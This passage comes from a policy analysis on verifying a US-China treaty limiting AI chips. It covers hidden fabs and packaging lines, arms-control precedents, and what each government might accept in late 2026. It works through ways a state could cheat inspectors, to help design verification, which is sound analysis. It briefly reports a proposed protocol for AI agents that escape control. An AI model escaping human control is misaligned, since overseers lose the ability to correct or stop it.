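Beijing claims Taiwan, so it might object to a treaty that treated the island as a state, but Chinese officials would want to know how many chips TSMC was making for American companies. Scher and colleagues point to an existing arrangement for nuclear power. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear plants under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

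### Hidden fabs and hidden output

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a fab capable of making frontier AI chips would today be too large and complex to keep secret. They expect this to remain true for some years. If dangerous models came to need far fewer chips, a smaller and simpler fab might be enough, but they think it would still be easier to find than the data centers that inspectors would then have to look for. They suggest tracking chipmaking machines as well as chips.

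A state probably couldn't build an advanced fab from nothing without being noticed. Such a plant can cost $20 billion and needs thousands of trained workers and a great deal of power and water. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes watching for new fabs among the measures a treaty could use. But that measure wouldn't detect a state making undeclared chips in a fab that is already known.

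A chip plant's boundaries can be unclear. SemiAnalysis describes two SMIC fabs joined by a bridge, with an automatic overhead track that carries wafers between them. They operate as a single fab but are separate under American export controls, and only one is on the list of restricted companies. Satellite photographs can show both buildings, but not whose wafers are inside. If a declaration covered only the restricted building, wafers could cross the bridge and leave through the other one uncounted. Declarations should therefore define a site by where wafers can travel, regardless of which company owns each part.

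AI chip production could also be hidden on lines that make phone chips. Huawei's 2023 launch of its Mate60 Pro phone drew the attention of American security officials because SMIC had made the phone's advanced processor despite export controls, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank. SMIC's ability to make such a chip came as a surprise, even though its factory was already known. SMIC makes Ascend AI processors with the same class of technology.

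Suppose SMIC declares that a line makes 10,000 wafers of phone chips a month, but 500 of them hold AI processors. At a 45 percent yield, those 500 wafers a month would supply about 120,000 undeclared two-die chips a year. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily tell AI chips from phone chips, mainly by the AI chips' HBM and specialized matrix-multiplication circuits. The memory isn't attached until packaging, and phone processors have some AI circuits too, but anyone who opened a box of wafers could see the difference in die size. A wafer holds about 460 phone processors of 137 square millimeters, compared with 90 of the larger AI dies. If 20 of the month's 400 boxes held AI processors, inspectors who opened 60 boxes at random would have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one of those 20.

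Huawei could defeat this check by dividing its AI processors into dies as small as a phone chip's and joining them in the package. The processors would be less efficient, and inspectors would have to examine the circuits to tell the dies from phone chips, which would expose the designs. A better solution is to make AI chips in separate buildings. Scher and colleagues mention that the IAEA publishes guidelines for designing nuclear plants that are easy to inspect. China is still expanding its advanced lines, so it could separate at least the new ones.

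The draft's rule on equipment sales has a loophole. Members may freely sell each other machines for making advanced chips other than AI chips, but a lithography machine can make both. Unless the annex closed this loophole, a fab could buy machines for phone chips without review and later use them to make AI processors.

A secret packaging line is more plausible than a secret fab. Packaging 270,000 chips a year, or about 740 a day, takes far less space and equipment than making the processors, and the machines are easier for China to buy. A state could take working dies that a fab had falsely declared as failures, combine them with undeclared memory, and package them in an ordinary-looking industrial building. Koopmanschap and Barten count packaging among the steps that only a few plants in the world can do. This is true of TSMC's best methods, but a state that accepted slower chips could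 choose from more methods.

Running 213,000 H100-equivalents would take over 200 megawatts at the power use Koopmanschap and Barten assume. They consider satellites reliable for detecting sites above 10 megawatts, so to avoid this the state would have to spread the chips over more than 20 smaller sites. But if it only wanted a reserve for a later breakout, it could leave them switched off in a warehouse. Once it expelled the inspectors, it could install the stored chips in declared data centers in place of older ones.

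### Missile plants and chemical plants

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, including the Soviet SS-20. But the plant at Votkinsk in Russia that had made the SS-20 still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's. Up to 30 American inspectors lived nearby and watched the gates, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspectors could weigh any vehicle big enough to carry a relevant missile, and X-ray some of them. Scher and colleagues note that the inspectors had no right to enter the plants, and that the arrangement could run for thirteen years.

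Gate monitoring would protect a fab's secrets in the same way, but chips are much easier to smuggle out than missiles. The 540,000 hidden dies in the yield example would weigh about 600 kilograms and fit in a van. Inspectors would have to check employees and open every package that left the site, including scrap. The INF inspectors also had a simpler task, because a single SS-20 would have proved a violation. A quota allows many chips, so inspectors would have to know the total.

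The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is closer to a chip treaty because many of the chemicals it covers have lawful uses. It sorts them into three schedules by the danger they pose. Companies declare production above set amounts, and inspectors visit their plants. According to Wasil and colleagues, the inspectors tour the plant, agree on a plan, examine the equipment and compare it with the plant's records. A chip treaty could check production of AI processors and HBM most closely, check phone-chip lines less closely, and send inspectors to older fabs only occasionally.

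The convention protects business secrets partly by having companies declare production of third-schedule chemicals only within broad ranges, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes. Those ranges would be too imprecise for a chip quota, since the yield example shows how many chips could go unnoticed within a range of five percentage points. Inspections of plants that make second-schedule chemicals last up to four days, but a wafer may take eight months to make, so a fab would need permanent inspectors or tamper-proof instruments.

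Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, declarations have worked well for plants that governments were willing to admit to. Scher and colleagues note that members have declared 97 facilities for making chemical weapons and verifiably destroyed most of them. Syria, however, left something out. It joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but inspectors never accepted its declaration as complete, and they later concluded that its air force had used sarin in March 2017. Any member may ask for a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, but none did in the convention's first 25 years.

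The record of other treaties suggests that inspectors need access beyond declared sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* finds no known major failure in the strongest verification systems, including those of the INF Treaty and the START treaties. It counts at most a few serious attempts to cheat, such as developing a banned missile, and all of them were discovered, though undetected cheating wouldn't appear in such a count. Earlier and weaker systems did fail, most notably nuclear safeguards before the 1990s, which concentrated on declared facilities. In the 1980s, Iraq did some of its secret nuclear work at Tuwaitha, a site inspectors regularly visited, but in buildings they weren't shown. SMIC's connected fabs could create the same problem.

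### What each limit requires

A production quota requires the most precise figures from factories but would let inspectors stay out of data centers. Under a training cap, inspectors don't need to know a fab's yield as long as they can account for every working die, but they need a permanent presence wherever the chips run. A fleet ceiling requires most of the factory checks plus a search for old stocks of chips. A ban on production would be simpler to verify than any of these limits because, as *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* points out, satellite images and electricity readings can help to show that a fab has shut down. That works only if the whole fab closes. If it keeps making phone chips, inspectors still have to open its shipments to check for AI chips.

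| Rule | What inspectors must count | Where they must go | What a cheat could hide | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap | Every new chip until installation, then the chip-hours at each site | Fabs, packaging plants, server assemblers and data centers | Training disguised as inference, and chips diverted before installation | Whether monitors can recognize training, especially when models generate their own training material |
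| Production quota | Wafers, working and failed dies, memory stacks, finished chips and their speed | Logic fabs, test sites, memory plants and packaging plants | Chips behind an understated yield, AI processors declared as phone chips, and a secret packaging line | True yields, old stocks of parts, and output of chips that don't use HBM |
| Fleet ceiling | Chips held at the start, plus production and imports, minus chips certified as destroyed | The same factories, plus ports, data centers and warehouses | Smuggled chips, stockpiles, and chips spread over many small sites | The first count, especially of smuggled and stockpiled chips |
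| Declarations alone | A sample of the sites, machines, wafer starts, yields and shipments that a state reports | Declared factories, and suspicious sites that nobody declared | Undeclared plants and output, though a state has less reason to hide chips it may lawfully make | How large the lawful reserve will become and what the state will do with it |

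## What Beijing and Washington would accept

As of December 2026, the United States and China have agreed to talk about the dangers of AI, but they have not agreed to limit chips, training or anything else that would slow its development. Neither government appears to have taken a public position on a training cap, a production quota or a fleet ceiling. We can therefore only infer what they would accept from what they say about AI in general, how they have treated other arms-control proposals, and what each would lose under such limits.

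### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. At the White House in September, they added a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report.

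The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, set out the aims of the dialogue in a speech on November 10. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, keep human judgment in command of the technology, and alert each other to serious incidents. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that he had also suggested protocols for AI agents that escape control and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Slowing development was not among these aims.

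Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision made with AI. Joe Biden and Xi's understanding of November 2024 covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that the new agreement appeared in no written statement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

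That week, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his preferred name for AI. But he then told a Fox News reporter that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, though not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). An international cap on compute would be hard to reconcile with either remark.

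The two presidents were due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) expected them to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce, which runs out on January 10.

Beijing shows no more interest in slowing down than Washington does. *Urgent* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua's report on the September agreement, describes an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that in Shenzhen, Xi asked for closer coordination to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, a request compatible with China building as many chips as it can.

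### Beijing's case

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposes using technological monopolies and unilateral coercion to hold other countries back. In September 2026, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China wanted the United Nations to have a central role in a "fairer and more equitable" system. A treaty drafted in Washington and run by a council of two would not fit that description well, though it would give China a veto it lacks in the General Assembly.

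Beijing's case against limiting chip production also rests on self-reliance. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that China should master the core technologies of AI, including advanced chips and basic software. In Beijing's account, the United States made this necessary by cutting off China's supply, so a limit on Chinese fabs would punish China for adapting to American restrictions.

The American rule of November 2026 on overseas data centers, issued days before Trump landed in Shenzhen, strengthened this complaint. It restricts the computing power that Chinese companies can rent, requires licenses for most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and gives data centers that already serve Chinese companies 90 days to get a license, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It can also apply to chips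 already installed abroad if their use changes, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed. It threatened countermeasures to protect China's "sovereignty, security and development interests", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion. China has some ways to retaliate, since its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later in November, as NDTV notes. Chipmakers and weapons manufacturers need all three.

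In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, Chen Hong, a scholar at East China Normal University, blamed the rule on domestic pressure and a power struggle between American departments. Global Times is a state-run newspaper, but American documents partly support him. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau said in its announcement (BIS, 2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that the government was split. A Chinese negotiator would worry that one department could undo what another had promised.

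Suspicion of American motives goes beyond export controls. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, who takes part in many discussions with American scholars, says many of his colleagues in security and defense regard safety talks as a trap to slow China down. According to News Times' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026), they point out that Trump has been loosening restrictions on AI at home. Jiang himself supports continued talks. His colleagues' argument would be much weaker if the United States stopped its own large training runs first, or at least on the same day.

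Most of these objections are to limits that one country imposes on another. A treaty that bound both countries would partly address them, so Beijing's statements do not rule one out. They are much less informative about whether China would accept equal rules that left it with the smaller stock of AI chips, and its record in other fields is a better guide.

### China's record with limits and inspectors

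China has consistently refused to negotiate numerical limits on its nuclear weapons. It has more than 600 warheads, the United States and Russia have over 5,000 each, and China says both countries should make substantial cuts before it accepts limits, according to Kang in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*. In 2020, Fu Cong, then the foreign ministry's head of arms control, said China would gladly join talks if the United States came down to its level, but that he knew this would not happen.

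China's position in chips is similar to its position in nuclear weapons. It has roughly an eighth as many warheads as the United States and between a seventh and a tenth of the computing capacity, and both are growing quickly. If Beijing reasoned about chips as it does about warheads, it would reject a fixed ratio outright and insist that the United States reduce its stock of chips first. That is an inference, and one difference makes it less certain. A few hundred warheads can deter an attack by a country with thousands, so China can wait for the others to disarm, but a few million chips don't give it the same security against a rival that trains a far more capable model.

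The Shenzhen summit did not change China's position on warheads. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin pledged to discuss reducing nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. China has also used nuclear talks as leverage, suspending consultations with Washington in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. It could do the same with an AI dialogue.

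China has been much more willing to accept inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It ratified the convention in 1997, declared its former weapons plants, and has since received hundreds of international inspections. Three features of the convention probably made this easier. Every member has the same limit of zero. The inspectors work for an international organization instead of a rival government. And the convention obliges Japan to destroy the chemical weapons that its army abandoned in China during the Second World War. A chip treaty could also use inspectors from an international organization, but it probably couldn't copy the other two features.

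A 1993 dispute over chemical weapons helps explain why China might resist inspections based on American intelligence. The United States claimed that a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After the ship had spent weeks at sea, inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. The United States did not apologize. A treaty that let either side demand a search of a suspicious building would need some penalty for repeated false alarms, or China would expect more false accusations.

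China has accepted nuclear inspections too, although as a nuclear-armed state it isn't obliged to. In the 1990s, Russia supplied centrifuges for a uranium enrichment plant at Hanzhong, in Shaanxi province, and China let the IAEA inspect the plant. This is one of the more useful precedents for chips, because China admitted inspectors to a sensitive plant in return for technology it wanted. But the plant was civilian, and China has other plants that inspectors don't visit.

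The best evidence that China might accept a production quota is that it accepted limits on its output of several industrial chemicals, including refrigerants, under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. China stopped making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for most uses in 2007, more than two years before its deadline, and an international fund paid its manufacturers $150 million to close their plants. But in 2019, scientists traced a rise in emissions of one banned CFC to eastern China. Emissions fell after the government cracked down.

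That bargain was generous. Rich countries had to stop first, China received money, and factories could switch to other refrigerants. A chip quota could offer the first two terms, but AI chips have no comparable substitute. China also never saw refrigerants as a source of national power, so the precedent shows only that it has no objection in principle to a quota on its factories.

### Washington's difficulties

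The Trump administration's stated strategy is to stay ahead in AI. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that Chinese models were behind AI-based cyberattacks and that the best defense was for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. A training cap would take that defense away. Existing models would still help to find and fix software vulnerabilities, but the laboratories could not train a stronger model to counter a new threat unless the treaty allowed an exception.

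In April, Bessent put the American lead in AI at only three to six months, according to the Miami Herald. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that he said in May he doubted there would be any AI talks if China were ahead. A small lead gives Washington a reason to freeze training while it is still ahead, but also makes cheating more frightening, because one hidden training run might erase the lead.

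An agreement that limited both countries would cost American companies more money than Chinese ones, because American companies own most of the world's AI chips and have invested on the assumption that they can keep buying more. Under a training cap, they could still earn money by serving customers. A production quota would directly hurt Nvidia and its suppliers, and Nvidia already opposes milder restrictions on its sales to China. Trump's warning about trillions of dollars of lost value suggests he would listen to these companies.

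The United States has resisted inspections on its own territory. The US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country for analysis. In 2001, the United States rejected a proposed inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because it might expose companies' secrets. A chip treaty with the same exceptions would be worth little to China, and China would demand the exceptions for itself.

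Most of the advanced processors that American companies use come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, so a quota on factories in the United States would miss most of the American supply. A useful quota would have to cover Taiwan, whose government Washington does not control and Beijing does not recognize. American officials would also have a military reason to resist a low quota or ceiling. If China blockaded Taiwan, American companies would lose most of their new chips while Chinese fabs kept running, and the United States would have to rely largely on the chips it already had. A treaty might need to let the United States replace lost Taiwanese output elsewhere, but Beijing would suspect that the clause was a way around the quota.

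A formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, and some want to go further than any of the proposals here. Representative Yassamin Ansari, for example, has called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. But William Yang of the International Crisis Group, quoted by NDTV, expects Democrats to push for stricter controls on chip sales to China. The politicians most open to a pause may be the least willing to relax those controls in exchange for one. Trump could make an executive agreement without the Senate, but he has two years left in office, and his successor could abandon it, as Trump abandoned the nuclear deal with Iran.

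### What each limit would cost

The first two columns of costs follow from how the limits work. The last column is inference.

| Limit | What Beijing gives up | What Washington gives up | Probable reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap | The chance to train a model better than the best American one, and secrecy at its data centers | New frontier models, and secrecy at many more data centers | Beijing could accept it if inspection were equal. Washington would find it harder |
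| Production quota at each side's current output | The growth of a chip industry that is still small | Growth in Nvidia's sales, and free use of Taiwan's factories | Beijing would refuse unless it got a great deal in return |
| Equal production quotas | Little, if the quota is above its own output | Most of its supply, if the quota is near China's output | Washington would refuse |
| Fleet ceilings in a fixed ratio | Any hope of catching up while the treaty lasts | Further growth | Beijing would refuse |
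| Equal fleet ceilings | Little until its fleet reached the ceiling | Part or most of its existing fleet | Beijing might accept. Washington would refuse a low ceiling |
| Factory declarations | Secrecy about yields, foreign parts and weak points in its supply chain | Secrecy about its suppliers' methods and customers | Both might accept a limited version |

A training cap is probably the easiest real limit for Beijing to accept. It would let China keep building fabs, use its chips for industry, and free itself from foreign suppliers. It would also stop American laboratories from pulling further ahead. But it would do less than the other real limits to prevent breakout, because China could keep producing chips, and that should be Washington's main worry. Washington might still sign a cap and accept a growing Chinese chip reserve, because its own reserve would grow faster in absolute terms.

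A production quota would be hard to agree on because the two countries' chip industries are so unequal. Under the middle estimate of Chinese output in 2028, capping both countries at China's level would cut Nvidia's expected production that year by almost 98 percent. If both countries froze output at current levels, China would be accepting the dependence that its policy is meant to end. A quota could in theory allow both countries some growth, with more for China, but the faster China's output grew, the less the quota would limit its breakout reserve.

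Chinese diplomats often cite per-person figures in climate negotiations, and they might do the same here. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so a per-person limit would entitle it to four times as many chips. Washington would not agree, but Beijing could use the argument as an opening position against a ratio based on the chips each country already has.

Equal ceilings best fit China's position on nuclear weapons, because the country with more would have to cut first. In the intermediate version, the American fleet shrinks as chips wear out while China's grows to a common level, which would let each government claim some success at home. But an American president would have to defend giving up most of a tenfold lead. That seems infeasible at present, though it might become more feasible if an AI system caused a serious disaster or the lead began to disappear anyway.

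### Relaxing export controls

Washington's most obvious offer is to lift some of its restrictions on chip sales. The most advanced chip that Chinese companies may buy under license is Nvidia's H200, and Bessent said after Shenzhen that they had ordered few, because China was trying to build its own industry. Beijing is unlikely to give up much for permission to buy more of a chip it already discourages its companies from buying.

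According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that export controls give up a huge market and speed up China's drive for self-sufficiency. That may have been right when the controls began. The lack of H200 orders suggests that lifting them now would not reverse the effect, since China has been cut off once and has reason to expect it to happen again. China might respond differently to an offer of Nvidia's best chips.

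China's chipmakers would gain more from foreign high-bandwidth memory, extreme ultraviolet machines, and foreign engineers to service their existing machines. But these would help China make more chips, which a production quota is supposed to prevent. Memory is the least risky of the three because sellers can stop delivering it. South Korean companies could sell China a fixed number of memory stacks each year if China agreed not to expand its own production of them. Inspectors could compare the number of stacks delivered with the number of chips that Chinese plants packaged. If China broke the agreement and deliveries stopped, its output of the most capable chips would fall once its stocks ran out.

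Chipmaking machines are the worst concession for Washington to offer, because the buyer can study them while the agreement lasts and keep using them after it collapses. If Washington offered any, it should do so late in a sequence of concessions, after a limit on factories had held for several years.

The American government must also be able to promise to lift controls. Because the November rule came from the executive branch, the president could withdraw it as part of a deal without asking Congress. But its legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale notes that the Commerce Department had advised that providing computing power as a service was outside its export rules, and had supported a bill to extend its authority. If the new Congress passed such a law, the rule would be less likely to be struck down in court but harder for a president to withdraw in a deal.

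### Supplying chips in return for factory limits

The United States could offer China finished chips if China agreed to limit its factories. If China froze its output at the 2026 level, it would give up about 1.3 million H100-equivalents over the next two years, according to the middle estimate. Nvidia could easily replace them, and American rules might already allow it to sell China more H200s than that.

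If the replacements went to data centers inside China, the fleet would still be about 7.4 million at the end of 2028. The gain would come only after a breakout. If China had not built spare capacity, its factories would add 1.1 million in the following year instead of 2.3 million, and the fleet would grow by 15 percent instead of 31. The slower growth would hardly affect a six-month breakout but would be a modest benefit in a long one.

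Renting chips in other countries would work better. If Chinese companies rented the 1.3 million chips in Malaysia or the Gulf states, the fleet inside China would be about 6.1 million, or 18 percent smaller, and the host governments could cut off the rented chips on the day China broke the agreement. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress expected Chinese companies' rented capacity to grow by more than 1.3 million chips by the end of 2027, so renting could have replaced all the chips China would lose by freezing its factories for two years.

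This makes the November rule awkward for a future treaty. The rule makes sense today, because Chinese companies can use rented chips to train frontier models. But under a training cap with inspectors at the data centers, rented chips would be the safest kind for China to have, from the American point of view. Washington could therefore offer to relax the rule in exchange for a limit on Chinese fabs, which would be much less risky than selling chips for use inside China.

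Beijing would object that it could lose the rented chips in any dispute, including one unrelated to AI. Diplomats have met the same problem with nuclear fuel. The United Arab Emirates agreed in 2009 not to enrich uranium and now buys fuel for its reactors from abroad. Iran refused similar offers because it did not trust foreign suppliers. In 2019, the IAEA opened a bank of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries whose suppliers cut them off for political reasons. China resembles Iran more than the Emirates because it already has the industry it would have to limit.

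A chip version of the fuel bank would need several host countries, none controlled by Washington or Beijing, and contracts that allowed a cutoff only after an agreed finding of a violation. Even then, the chips would contain American technology and need American software. China would probably accept such an arrangement for at most part of its growth.

### Inspecting both sides equally

Equal inspection would answer much of China's complaint that the United States wants rules only for others. It would also be risky for both countries. SMIC's figures could help Washington target new export controls, and Chinese officials who visited TSMC or Micron could learn methods that SMIC and CXMT have not mastered.

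An international staff, using the neutral accounting methods described earlier, would reduce both dangers. Washington could also promise not to use treaty information to choose export control targets, but nobody could prove that it had kept the promise, since American intelligence might have found the same weak point by other means. A stronger commitment would freeze the list of controlled machinery and parts for as long as declarations continued. This would give China a reason to keep declaring, but the United States could not tighten its rules while China complied.

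The two sides would probably not face the same number of inspections, even with equal inspection rights. Most of China's advanced chip production is at home, while the American supply chain runs through Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Chinese negotiators would reasonably ask for access to the whole chain, and those governments would want a say in the treaty. South Korea and Japan might agree in return for stable trade with China. In Taiwan, the inspectors would have to come from an international body, because its government could hardly let officials from Beijing into its most important factories.

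### Declarations first, limits later

If no limit is acceptable now, the two governments could begin by exchanging information. The incident channel agreed in September is a small step toward this. They could next declare their largest data centers and advanced fabs, report output in broad ranges, and let an international body check a few sites. In *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), Fudan University's AI governance center described the task for the year's summits as moving from a procedural breakthrough to practical cooperation and risk management. Declarations would be a practical step that didn't require either side to slow down.

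China accepted this sort of measure with Russia, a partner it trusts, in 2009, when the two agreed to notify each other of ballistic missile launches. They later extended the agreement. China's communication with Washington has been less reliable. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Exchanges on fixed dates would be more reliable than a hotline, because a missed exchange would itself be a warning.

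Going slowly would let the fleets keep growing. In the middle estimate, China's would more than double during two years of declarations without limits, and the American fleet would grow by a much larger number of chips. The first agreement should therefore set a date on which limits take effect unless both sides vote to postpone them. Trump and Xi would probably balk at that, but without such a date the declarations could continue for years while the declared breakout reserves became harder to reduce.

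The governments would also have to choose which year's figures to base the later limits on. An amendment to the Montreal Protocol set China's limits on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of newer refrigerants, according to its output from 2020 to 2022. Chinese manufacturers expanded production in those years to secure larger quotas, some selling at a loss. Chipmakers would have the same incentive if a treaty promised to base quotas on declared output. Using figures from before the talks began would remove that incentive but lock in the American lead. A common ceiling, set without reference to either country's past output, would avoid both problems, but Washington would have to be willing to discuss one below its current fleet.
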